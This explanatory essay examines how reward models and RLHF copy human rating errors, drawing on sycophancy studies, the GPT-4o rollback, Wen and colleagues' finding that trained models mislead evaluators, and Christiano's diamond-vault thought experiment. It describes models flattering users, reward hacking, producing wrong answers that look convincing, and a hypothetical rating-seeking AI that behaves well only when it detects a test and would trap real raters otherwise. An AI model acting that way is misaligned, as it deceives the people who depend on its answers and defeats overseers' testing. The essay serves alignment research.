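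Reinforcement learning amplifies biases in a similar way. In its idealised form, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(βR), where R is the reward and β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose a model is equally likely to give two equally good answers, but the longer one's reward is 0.62 higher because of its length. At β = 1, the trained model gives the longer answer 65 per cent of the time, as often as raters chose it, but at β = 5 it does so 96 per cent of the time.

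Experiments support the general account, but the direction of the effect depends on the reward model and the prompts. Shapira and colleagues found that, as N increased, best-of-N made answers more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had a higher average score than correction, and less sycophantic on prompts where correction scored higher. Sharma and colleagues found that best-of-N with the Claude 2 reward model reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured. Two kinds increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, but the model was already sycophantic before that stage, so earlier training must have contributed.

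Blocking one bias can also push a model towards another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters against a leading public reward model. In some runs, they subtracted points for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words) in an answer. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but they also became overconfident, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Neither problem occurred in the runs without the penalty.

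Lamparth and colleagues explain that the pressure for high scores moved from length to confidence. This is plausible because the reward model was one of the five in the study of hedges, all of which favoured direct answers. The length penalty may also have discouraged hedges simply because they add words. In either case, a developer who checked only answer length would have counted the change as a success. The researchers reviewed 30 published attempts to reduce such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out this kind of substitution.

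### Whether training makes errors harder to catch

An answer can exploit a reward model without fooling people. For example, a model might learn to fill its answers with pointless jargon that the reward model scores highly but readers dislike. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary feedback training makes wrong outputs more convincing to people themselves.

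In one task, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people experienced in such reading had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. The researchers drew 250 questions for each task. People judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

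The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two chatbots. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they imitated one by rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests available. They chose two because people in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. This reward agreed with individual evaluators almost as well as they agreed with each other (correlations of .59 and .63).

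Training barely improved correctness, but evaluators approved more of the outputs in all three cases. The table gives the rise in approval in percentage points, along with how often evaluators were wrong and how often they accepted a wrong output, before and after training. For a fair comparison, the acceptance rates for wrong outputs cover only questions that the model got wrong both times.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators wrong | Wrong outputs accepted |
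|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first case, evaluators' accuracy fell from slightly above chance to below it. Between 71 and 90 per cent of evaluators, depending on the case, made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible people can't account for the results. The evaluators didn't put in less effort either. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on the programs it wrote after training than on those it wrote before.

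Flaws in the reward seem to have caused the problem, because when Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. With the flawed rewards, the question-answering model learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the students' three to five tests even when it was wrong. Those tests had not appeared in training, so what the model had learned also worked on new tests of the same simple kind.

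This is stronger evidence about human error than a biased score from a reward model, because the outputs fooled both people and the proxy. But the programming model's training used no rating data, so that result shows what happens when a common way of checking programs becomes the target. Both models were also small, at 7 billion parameters. The raters behind the first reward model had no time limit, while the evaluators had three minutes, so some of the new errors might have disappeared with more time. However, many real ratings come from people who spend even less time on them.

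### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it days later because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The GPT-4o update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them individually. One of them added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that users' ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. In its first statement, which Willison quotes in his blog post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company admitted that it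 had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The problem then got past review partly because of ratings. OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-release tests didn't include one for sycophancy, and it released the model because the other results were favourable. Held-out ratings have the same problem on a smaller scale, since people who enjoy agreement will approve of a model that has learned to agree with them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes experiments in which users rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality and were more willing to use the models that gave them again.

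OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had noticed a problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

The episode shows that user ratings can mislead a large developer in both training and testing. It is weaker evidence about how much the thumbs-up data contributed, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with the same update without that reward. The update also included several other changes, including one to how the model used its memory of past conversations, which OpenAI says can worsen sycophancy in some cases.

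### Sycophancy in newer systems

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch. Much of the detailed evidence is about older assistants, so it can't show whether such measures have worked in the ones people use now. Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants from 2023, all now superseded. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions when a user challenged its answer. Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent when the user suggested a wrong answer, while GPT-4 was affected least.

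The 2026 studies mostly measure how strongly public reward models favour sycophantic answers. This preference has weakened since DeBERTa, but unevenly. In tests by Fein and colleagues, a newer model from the Allen Institute for AI still sided with users' wrong suggestions 58 per cent of the time, nearly as often as DeBERTa. Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by deleting the direction in the model's internal activity that best distinguished agreement. The same method worked fairly well for biases about length and hedging, but whenever it reduced agreement with wrong suggestions, it also had drawbacks, such as reducing agreement with right ones.

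These figures don't measure how often a current chatbot will endorse a user's mistake, because companies usually combine several rewards and don't publish the reward models behind their main products. A chatbot that assigns high probability to the right answer may also almost never produce the sycophantic one, and in the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, a biased reward then has almost nothing to amplify. The risk is greater on questions where the model produces both kinds of answer, because the reward then determines which kind training reinforces.

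## Why would a model keep copying mistakes in situations unlike its training?

Studies of reward models mostly show them repeating people's mistakes on the kinds of questions people had rated. Whether the mistakes carry over to other questions depends on which rule a model learned from the labels. Christiano and colleagues compare a model that predicts the human answer with one that reports its own conclusions. The two can fit the same labels but give opposite answers when something fools people. This argument is a thought experiment about a vault, and they did not train a model to test it.

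### The diamond in the vault

The vault is a building that guards a diamond. It has a camera and many actuators, which are devices that let a computer act on the building. Together, the actuators can stop very sophisticated burglars. The owner can watch the room through the camera but doesn't know how to operate all the actuators, so an AI system does it.

The system's central component is a predictor that takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera will record if the vault carries out those actions. People judge how good some of these predicted videos look, and a second model learns to predict their judgments. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video would get a good judgment. Many of the possible sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people have to judge them by the predicted video.

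Suppose the search finds a sequence that ends with a thief putting a screen in front of the camera and leaving with the diamond. The screen shows a diamond on a pedestal, so the predicted video looks perfect. But the predictor must have taken the screen into account, because otherwise it would have forecast an empty pedestal. In that sense the predictor has the information that the diamond is gone, but the owner can't learn this from its output.

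An obvious solution is to ask the predictor. Christiano and colleagues imagine giving it a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. As in their baseline, people would train the reporter only on cases they can judge with confidence. For example, they could let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering would be clumsy enough to see.

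### Two reporters that agree in training

To work out what such training might produce, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people both reason with a Bayes net, which is a set of variables with probabilities describing how they depend on each other. A person's net might have a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there.

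A direct translator works out the person's variables from the predictor's, so it gives the answer that people should believe. To answer a question about the diamond, it searches the points in space for the diamond, then reports which of the person's options that place belongs to. A human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and gives the answer that a person who saw them would believe, even if that answer is wrong.

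| What happens | What the camera shows | What people conclude | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | The diamond | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| The thief takes the diamond in full view | An empty pedestal | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| The thief takes it after taping a crooked photo over the lens | A crooked photo | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| The thief takes it behind a perfect screen | The diamond | Safe | Gone | Safe |
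| A trick of the light hides the diamond | An empty pedestal | Gone | Safe | Gone |

The reporters agree in the first three cases because people judge those correctly. Labels for these cases can't favour either reporter, no matter how many labels are collected. The reporters disagree in the last two cases, which a careful trainer would leave out of the training data.

The simulator gives a wrong answer about the screen even though the model has the information to answer correctly, since the predictor used the screen to forecast the picture. Christiano and colleagues count a case as a failure only if the model has this information, understands the question and still gives a clearly wrong answer. The simulator can do this without aiming to deceive anyone, because it is only doing what gave it a low loss in training. But if the vault uses its answers to choose between plans, a plan that fools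 people will again look as good as one that protects the diamond.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that real neural networks are much messier than Bayes nets. They use the simple case because they want a training method that works however the predictor reasons. In their approach, one researcher proposes a method and another looks for a plausible situation in which it fails. A single such situation is enough to reject the method, even if it is unlikely. The vault example shows that training on easy questions can't guarantee honest answers to hard ones, but it doesn't show how often the training would fail. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that the training would work, because the predictor has already worked out what is going on and putting that into words may be the most natural way to answer.

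### Which reporter is simpler?

If the labels contain no mistakes, the choice between the two reporters depends on inductive bias. Learning methods often favour simpler rules, and the direct translator looks simpler because it only has to define each human concept in the predictor's terms, whereas the simulator needs a complete model of how people reason about the vault.

However, the simulator's complexity depends only on the people, while the translator's also depends on the predictor. Christiano and colleagues give the example of counting the people in a room. If the predictor reasons about solid objects, the translation is fairly short. It gets longer if the predictor reasons about molecules, and even longer for atoms and then for the fields physicists use to describe particles. A person's way of counting people stays the same in every case, so at some point simulating the person could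 become simpler than translating.

They also give a version set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only the number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, and explain these counts using a few kinds of moving and flickering objects. A translator has to identify the pattern of cells that makes up each object, so it becomes more complicated as the patterns get larger, while a simulator only has to model how people expect the objects to behave.

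Christiano and colleagues admit that the physics example isn't very realistic and that the complexity of the physical world is finite. But they think translation may already be quite complicated for existing networks, whose inner workings are hard to describe. The simulator would also be simpler if it could reuse a model of people already in the predictor.

### How many wrong labels would it take?

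Mistakes in the labels favour the simulator over the translator because only the simulator predicts them. If the translator starts with an advantage, it can remain favoured despite some mistakes, and a calculation with invented numbers illustrates how many.

Taking logarithms to base 2 gives the loss in bits. A label adds one bit to a model's loss if the model gave it a probability of one half, two bits if it gave it a quarter, and so on. Inductive bias can also be measured in bits. Suppose the direct translator starts 2,000 bits ahead, perhaps because its rule takes 2,000 fewer bits to write down, and training picks the reporter with the lower total.

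Where people judge correctly, let both reporters give the label a probability of 0.99, so that these labels don't change the gap. Where people make a systematic mistake, let the translator give the wrong label a probability of 0.01 and the simulator 0.99. Each mistake then costs the translator

log₂(0.99 / 0.01) ≈ 6.6 bits

more than it costs the simulator. About 302 mistakes cancel the advantage of 2,000 bits. In a dataset of a million labels, that is an error rate of 0.03 per cent.

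Correct labels don't help the translator recover, because both reporters predict them equally well. If one label in 1,000 contains a systematic mistake, the translator loses its lead after about 302,000 labels. Collecting more data of the same quality therefore makes the wrong result more likely. This is one reason Christiano and colleagues are interested in training a reporter on less data. They note that if 10,000 examples were enough, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would clearly be tolerable.

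Only errors that the simulator can predict count towards the 302. If raters press the wrong button by accident 1 per cent of the time, the best either reporter can do is give the wrong label a probability of 0.01, so neither gains on the other. Partly predictable errors count for less. Suppose a certain reflection fools 60 per cent of raters and the simulator predicts that rate. It gains 5.9 bits on the translator when a rater is wrong and loses 1.3 bits when a rater is right, for an average gain of 3.0 bits per label. About 660 such labels would cancel the translator's lead. If the reflection fooled only 10 per cent of raters, it would take about 9,600.

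The calculation also leaves out a third candidate, a translator with exceptions. Suppose one reflection in the glass causes all 302 mistakes, and it takes 50 bits to describe when the reflection occurs and what people say then. A translator with this exception can predict the mistakes as well as the simulator does, and it is still 1,950 bits ahead. It will repeat the mistake about the reflection but give an honest answer about the screen.

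The variety of mistakes therefore matters more than their number. At 50 bits each, exceptions for 40 kinds of mistake use up the translator's whole 2,000-bit advantage. With 60 kinds that each occur 20 times, the plain translator is nearly 6,000 bits behind the simulator, and the translator with exceptions is 1,000 bits behind. The simulator comes out ahead because one model of a person accounts for all 60 kinds. Because it uses that model, it will also make a kind of mistake that never appeared in the labels.

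Nobody knows how to measure the starting advantage in a real network, and it could be negative. Training also changes a single network in small steps rather than comparing finished reporters and choosing the best, so it may settle on a rule that works well enough without ever reaching one that fits slightly better. The calculation therefore shows which rule the labels favor, and training may find a different one.

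### Pointing at a strawberry

Yudkowsky had already made a related argument in an online explainer, Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*. In his example, people want an AI to put a strawberry on a pedestal, so they teach it what a strawberry is by showing it objects through a webcam. One person puts the objects on the pedestal, and another presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there.

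Each label is the last step in a chain of causes. A farm grows a strawberry, the first person puts it on the pedestal, and the second person sees it, decides that it is a strawberry and presses the button. The trainers want the AI to learn about the strawberry, but concepts that refer to later steps fit the labels better, because later steps reflect the earlier ones and any errors made along the way. If a convincing plastic strawberry gets into the training data, the second person presses the button anyway, and an AI that has learned "whatever the second person takes for a strawberry" predicts this better than one that has learned "strawberry".

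Arbital also describes the second person slipping on a banana peel and accidentally labelling a scarf as a strawberry. Neither strawberries nor her beliefs about them explain this label. To predict it, the AI would have to account for the banana peel on the floor. The mistake is random error for a model that observes only the pedestal, but a model that also observes the floor could predict it. More capable models might therefore be able to predict mistakes that weaker ones can only treat as random.

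The AI also can't experiment to find out which concept the trainers meant. If it makes a plastic strawberry, the person presses the button, and the result supports the wrong concept. If the AI presses the button itself, the result supports an even worse concept, in which only the button matters.

In Arbital, Yudkowsky also argues that an AI could pass every test during development because it understands strawberries but not people. It can't yet use the concept that depends on what people believe, so it may learn the intended one. The problem would appear only once the AI understood people well enough for the other concept to fit the labels better. For this to happen, something must still be pushing the AI to fit the labels. A model whose training has finished won't reinterpret old labels, so the danger is greatest if training continues, or if the AI itself treats the labels as evidence about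 what it should do.

Yudkowsky wrote on Arbital that the problem "doesn't seem impossible to navigate as a machine learning problem", and suggested building a toy version in which the simulated labeller makes regular mistakes. His main doubt was whether forbidding the AI to model the labeller would work, because the AI might define a strawberry by properties so complicated that the definition contained an implicit model of the labeller.

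Christiano and colleagues agree that the best predictor of the labels would model the labeller, but think other parts of the problem should come first. They see several promising ways to remove or tolerate mistakes in the labels, and point out that training might produce the human simulator even if the labels were perfect. They also argue that a method that favours the honest reporter when the labels are perfect will still favour it when there are few enough mistakes; in the invented example, the margin is 301 mistakes.

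The two positions are compatible, because Yudkowsky's conclusion is about the limiting case of an extremely intelligent system that fits the labels as well as possible. If people make systematic mistakes at a constant rate and the data is unlimited, the mistakes eventually outweigh any fixed advantage the translator has. Real training uses a limited number of labels, so the practical disagreement is over whether that advantage would outweigh the number of mistakes careful people make.

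### Item 20 and the replies to it

Yudkowsky made the argument again in 2022, in a much more pessimistic form, as item 20 of *AGI Ruin*, the list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone that he wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His claim that maximising human ratings would be fatal comes from this item. He also writes there, as quoted in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, that the best explanation of people's answers is one that predicts their systematic errors. He calls this a fact "about the environment, not the optimizer", meaning that it holds whatever learning method people use.

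Earlier items on the list explain why he thinks behaviour off distribution matters so much. MIRI argues that people can only train an AI in conditions where its mistakes are survivable. The dangerous conditions will therefore always differ from those in training, and good behaviour has to carry over to them without practice. According to the list, problems may also appear only once a system is highly intelligent, or return after an early fix seemed to work.

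The argument depends on the system optimising for ratings, so it doesn't establish what a particular model will learn. One speaker in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* defends item 20 but accepts that it doesn't rule out people training an AI on labelled examples of happy and unhappy humans, asking it for more happy ones and getting what they wanted.

The other speaker suggests that this could work with enough examples. The AI might be given a trillion descriptions of happy situations, such as picnics and films with friends, and of similar ones that aren't happy, such as a camping trip that someone hates. It wouldn't learn exactly what the speaker means by happiness, but the examples might rule out every misunderstanding that matters.

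The first speaker replies that the AI would probably form a concept of happiness even without labels, because the concept is useful for understanding people. He worries about which concept the AI will act on. Wherever happiness and high ratings diverged in training, an AI that pursued high ratings would have earned more reward, so training would favour that aim. The calculation about the vault applies to aims as well. A trillion examples rule out many wrong concepts of happiness, but they can't rule out "whatever gets high ratings" if the ratings provide the labels.

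*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* gives a stronger reply, based on the order in which a model learns things. Early in training, a model won't have a detailed picture of the people who rate it. It will first learn simple aims, such as not hurting anyone, and these might survive even after it learns how the ratings work. This could happen because training changes a model in small steps, and there is little pressure to replace a rule that already gets nearly all the labels right.

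The speaker who makes this reply also recognises that it requires the model to generalise to the right degree. After penalties for stabbing, shooting and freezing people, the model has to learn a general rule against harming people's bodies. If it generalises too little, it may treat stabbing with a different make of knife as acceptable. If it generalises too far, it learns a rule against anything raters disapprove of, and will then avoid harming people only where it predicts that raters would disapprove.

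The other speaker describes how such a model could pass its tests. Suppose trainers put it in a simulation where it could lock the raters into suits that force them to press the thumbs-up button. If the model pursued high ratings and had detected the simulation, it would leave the simulated raters alone, because trapping them would earn it a low rating from the real raters. A model that cared about people would behave the same way in the test. Outside the simulation, the model that pursued high ratings would lock up the real raters.

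Neither speaker offers an experiment, so the exchange doesn't settle whether early aims survive. It does show that the argument assumes a capable model. The model in the last example has to understand its raters, recognise a simulation and plan with both in mind, which takes far more ability than predicting that people like long answers.

### Surface rules and models of the rater

If raters mistakenly preferred longer answers in training, a reward model might learn only the rule "longer is better". As with the overlap rule for the robot hand, the model would then repeat the error in new cases without representing the raters. It would also make the error in some cases where the raters wouldn't have.

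A model of the rater would have learned the reason people preferred the longer answers, perhaps that they took length as a sign of effort. It would give long answers the same advantage in familiar cases but behave differently in unfamiliar ones. The table compares the two with a judge that scores only correctness. It assumes that the training data contained no very long answers and no invented quotations, and that raters wouldn't check a quotation.

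| New answer | "Longer is better" | Model of the rater | Judge of correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, padded to a full page | High score | High score | Low score |
| Right, padded to fifty pages | High score | Low score | High score |
| Wrong and short, with an invented quotation | Low score | High score | Low score |

The surface rule misjudges the fifty-page answer in a way no rater would, because it extends an old preference beyond the point where people stop sharing it. The model of the rater correctly predicts that people would get tired of reading, but it also predicts that they would trust the invented quotation, a mistake that appears nowhere in its training data. A surface rule could predict a new kind of human mistake only by luck.

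The errors measured in reward models so far look more like the result of surface rules than of a model of the raters. A good model of the raters would probably not have rewarded the added jargon in the *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* study, and it would have better predicted which flattering answers people chose. This evidence is indirect, and a network could combine many surface rules with a partial model of what raters know.

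People will complain if a chatbot's answers keep getting longer, but they are slower to notice errors that match their own judgment. Improving a reward model's predictions of human choices could therefore remove the obvious errors and make the remaining ones harder to notice.

### Blind spots without slips

People don't notice everything they can understand. A model that copied their judgments exactly would copy these lapses too, and trainers could use the lapses to detect it. Christiano and colleagues consider having one person operate the vault while trying to fool another who is watching. The operator knows what happened, so the operator's labels are right even when the watcher would be wrong.

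Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and uses number 9 to tamper with the picture. The watcher happens to think of numbers 12, 17 and 90, checks for those and decides nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates the watcher disagrees with the label, while the direct translator agrees with it. With enough labels like this, training should favour the translator over this simulator.

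But the labels can't rule out a better simulator. Christiano and colleagues describe a reporter that still reasons within the human picture of the world, but reasons as well as it can instead of copying how well people reason. It checks for all 100 flaws, finds number 9 and gives the right answer. It may miss some tampering that the operator thought of, but only when the predictor hasn't detected it, and then the direct translator would be wrong too. The direct translator therefore fits the operator's labels no better than this simulator does.

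This reporter fails when the explanation is something nobody understands. The predictor might learn that a harmless-looking series of operations can corrupt the camera's memory through a physical effect in transistors that nobody knows about. People could not detect the tampering however carefully they reasoned, so this reporter answers that the diamond is safe when the direct translator would answer that it is gone.

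The improved simulator therefore avoids people's slips, which are mistakes they could have corrected with more thought, but keeps their blind spots. If hurried raters provide the labels, a reporter that copies their predictable slips has the lower loss, but the improved simulator does better if the labels come from careful people who know what happened. Cleaning up the labels could thus produce a reporter that avoids these slips but is still wrong about things people don't understand.

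These errors would be hard to find by testing, because the testers have the same blind spots. A reporter that spots flaws the testers missed will seem to be reporting what the predictor has learned, and will look more trustworthy than one that copies the testers' slips. If scientists later discover the effect in transistors, people can label cases that involve it, but the improved simulator can then use the new knowledge too and fit those labels. It will still be wrong about anything the predictor has learned that people don't know.

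Christiano and colleagues see no reason to expect human science to catch up with the predictor using similar resources, even with AI doing much of the research. They compare AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with an imagined system that could also explain why each protein folds as it does. The second might take far more computation to train. If so, developers could have the resources to build a predictor long before they had enough to explain its predictions.

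## Why would a model reuse what it knows about people?

The comparisons so far include a complete model of people in the human simulator's complexity. But a system that forecasts events involving people needs such a model anyway. If it can reuse that model to answer questions, answering as a person would may add very little complexity. Christiano made this argument in 2021, before the report on the vault. It is the main theoretical case for the mechanism claim, that models copy human mistakes by using a general model of people.

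### From predicting people to answering like them

In Christiano's example, a system watches several days of video and answers questions about what will happen next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. People supply the training answers by looking at what happened after each video ended.

To forecast Alice's evening, the system needs a world model, an internal representation of what exists and how it changes. Alice is a person, so a good world model has to cover what people notice and want and how they react, including how they answer questions.

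The raters and their answers are part of the same world, so a good enough world model can predict what a rater will answer about Alice. To answer every question as a rater would, the system needs only a pointer, a short instruction for picking out its prediction of the rater's answer from all its other predictions.

Honest answering seems to need more. The world model may contain nothing that neatly matches a word, so the system needs rules that link its own concepts to "train", "home" and every other word a question might use. Few of these rules follow from one another, because nothing about a train determines what people call it. The full set of rules is therefore longer than the pointer, and if both fit the labels and training favors shorter solutions, the system will learn the pointer.

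The difference would matter if someone blackmailed Alice and hid it from the raters. The system might need to represent the blackmail to predict where she goes that evening. An honest system would report the blackmail when asked, but a system that used the pointer would answer like a rater who had noticed nothing wrong.

Christiano calls the honest way of answering "intended" and the other way "instrumental", because the second gives good answers only as a means to a low loss. If the loss measures how well a system predicts people's answers, the intended policy is the direct translator and the instrumental one is the human simulator. The instrumental policy is a broader idea than the human simulator, since a system trained on some other score could also learn to give whatever answers score well.

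*A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* describes a system that learns both to make money for its owner and to answer questions, such as why Alice has just wired $1,000 to the owner's account. Reuse would be especially easy for this system because making money already requires predicting people. It would have the machinery to imitate their answers even if no one asked it questions.

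### What the 9,000-bit gap assumes

Christiano illustrates the argument with made-up sizes. The world model takes N bits to describe, where N is a trillion. The part that gives honest answers takes another 10,000 bits, and the part that predicts human answers takes another 1,000:

direct translator = N + 10,000

human simulator = N + 1,000

The world model cancels out, leaving a gap of 9,000 bits. This is less than a hundred-millionth of the total, but if each extra bit halves a rule's starting probability, the simulator starts out 2^9,000 times as probable as the translator. In the earlier calculation, the translator began 2,000 bits ahead, and about 302 mistakes in the labels erased that lead. Here it begins 9,000 bits behind, so the simulator remains more probable even if the labels contain no mistakes.

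These figures assume that the world model can predict the raters' answers. That has to be checked empirically for each system, and a network that only forecasts the weather presumably has no model of people to reuse. The figures also assume that the predicted answer is easy to find. The system may already forecast what Alice will tell a colleague, but raters don't appear in most of the videos. It would have to work out what a rater would say if asked, and the 1,000 bits have to cover both setting up this imaginary question and reading off the reply.

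The figure of 10,000 bits is more doubtful. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up by one of Christiano's collaborators on the problem, describes the two ways of answering as programs that share a world model. The honest program translates the question into the system's internal language, finds the answer and translates it back. The imitating program treats the question as a string of characters and looks for a prediction of how a person would reply, so it doesn't need to interpret the question.

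Let W be the world model, T the translation and P the pointer, and write K(T | W) for the number of extra bits it takes to describe T to someone who already has W. The simulator is simpler only if

K(P | W) < K(T | W)

The 10,000 bits are what it takes to describe the translation on its own. A world model that predicts what people say must already contain a lot of information about what their words mean, so K(T | W), the number of bits needed to describe the translation given the world model, could be much smaller. The gap therefore depends on the assumption that the system can use its model of people to predict their answers but not to learn their language. Christiano wrote that it wasn't clear whether a simpler honest system exists.

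The comparison also assumes that both systems fit the labels equally well, which may not hold if people write answers in their own words. According to a comment on *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, most questions have many correct wordings, and predicting which one a person will choose takes a fairly good understanding of how they think. Suppose ten wordings are equally natural and the rater always uses the same one. A translator that uses only the facts gives that wording a probability of 0.1, so it loses about 3.3 bits per label to a simulator that predicts the wording exactly. Over 1,000 labels, that adds up to about 3,300 bits, even though the rater has made no mistakes.

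Imitation rewards a system for using its model of people even on questions that people answer correctly. This doesn't show that training would produce false answers, because a system could take the content of its answers from its own knowledge and use its model of people only to choose the words. The reply to the comment suggests penalising an answer only when it is unambiguously worse than another, so that wording would no longer matter.

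### Simulating people from scratch

When Christiano published the argument, he didn't know whether reuse was a core difficulty or a fairly unimportant special case. By the end of 2021, he and his colleagues had moved it to an appendix of the vault report. The appendix is about weight-sharing, where two parts of a system use some of the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Christiano and colleagues write that if the predictor and the reporter are trained together, reuse of the predictor's model of people "seems almost inevitable", but they did not test this.

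They still treat reuse as the less basic worry, because a reporter that can't access the predictor's model of people could build its own. A method that prevented this too would have to favour honesty for some reason other than simplicity. Since the two kinds of simulator behave alike in most other respects, such a method would probably work against both.

Simulating people from scratch is also possible in more systems, because the predictor doesn't need to represent people already. For example, if a predictor only forecasts temperatures inside a furnace, a reporter trained on people's answers about the furnace could still learn how those people read the gauges, including how they misread them.

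The predictor's model of people could in principle also help an honest reporter, since knowing what words mean gives information about the people who use them. Christiano's proposed fix relies on this. But Christiano and colleagues expect such methods only to cancel the advantage of reuse. That would still leave the case where the predictor has no model of people.

Reuse also complicates one of their ideas for coping with mistakes in the labels, which is to train the reporter on less data. Sharing weights with the predictor is an easy way to make a reporter learn quickly, but it could also make the reporter more likely to imitate people. They say that avoiding this would take hard work, and that an honest reporter may therefore need a lot of data after all.

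### Objects in the Game of Life

Christiano and colleagues work out their Game of Life example in enough detail to compare the two reporters as programs. The people in it see only counts of live cells. They recognise five kinds of object, such as a four-cell object that stays still and a five-cell object that moves diagonally, and call everything else "active" or "stable". They expect, for example, that objects that collide become active, and that an active region has a 10 per cent chance of turning stable at each step and a 2 per cent chance of sending out a diagonal mover.

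The predictor and the people both start with many possible histories, discard those that don't match the counts, and rescale the probabilities of the rest. The predictor's histories list every cell, while the people's list objects.

Suppose someone asks how likely a diagonal mover is to be in a certain place at a certain time. The direct translator adds up the probabilities of the predictor's histories that have the right pattern of cells there, while the human simulator uses only each history's counts.

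Larger objects favour the simulator, because Christiano and colleagues assume that the description of a pattern grows in proportion to its number of cells, while the description of its behaviour grows more slowly. For example, an object made of a million cells might just move in a straight line.

*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, an earlier draft of the example, notes that it leaves out the fact that people and cameras are part of the world they observe. The predictor therefore has no model of people to reuse, but some invented numbers show what would change if it did. Suppose each of the five objects fits in a square box and takes one bit per cell to describe, people's expectations take 2,000 bits, and extracting the counts and applying the expectations takes another 100. A simulator that can reuse expectations already in the predictor needs only the 100 bits. The table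 gives the total number of bits.

| Size of each object's box | Direct translator | Simulator built from scratch | Simulator that reuses a model of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 cells | 80 | 2,100 | 100 |
| 10 by 10 cells | 500 | 2,100 | 100 |
| 30 by 30 cells | 4,500 | 2,100 | 100 |

With the smallest objects, translation is simplest even if the simulator can reuse the predictor's model of people. With boxes of 10 by 10 cells, the simulator is simpler only if it can reuse that model, so a method that prevented reuse would solve the problem. Above about 20 by 20 cells, the simulator is simpler even without reuse, so preventing reuse doesn't help.

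Patterns with a regular structure would take fewer bits than the table assumes, so the translator could keep its advantage for longer. It is an empirical question whether, for a trained network, real concepts such as "diamond" are like large patterns or small ones.

The earlier draft also describes how the simulator would fail. The people in the draft know about gliders (which move diagonally), still regions and "soup" (which keeps changing). They protect an important glider with thick walls of still cells. An adversary turns part of a wall into a special soup that keeps its own cell counts constant, and can then knock the glider off course. The direct translator would report soup in the wall, but the simulator would report an intact wall, because people can't see anything change. People label the draft's training data with hindsight, but that wouldn't help here, because the later counts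 look normal too.

### Has a language model already learned the translation?

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict a huge amount of text before anyone trains it to answer questions. To do this well, it presumably has to connect words with whatever it represents about the world, so pretraining may already have supplied most of the translation. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* raises a version of this objection to its own argument, calling it very plausible that a world model containing people would provide all the missing bits.

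The objection is stronger because the people who write text believe different things. To predict what both an astronomer and someone who thinks the Earth is flat would write, a model needs to represent what "the Earth is round" means separately from whether the writer believes it.

In Christiano's example, the result depends on how many of the honest translator's 10,000 bits pretraining supplies. If it supplies 9,500, the translator needs another 500 bits and the pointer needs 1,000, so the translator has a 500-bit advantage. About 76 systematic mistakes in the labels, at 6.6 bits each, would cancel this advantage. If pretraining supplies only 8,000 bits, the translator needs 1,000 more bits than the pointer. Pretraining could also reduce the number of bits the pointer needs, because predicting text mostly means predicting what people will write.

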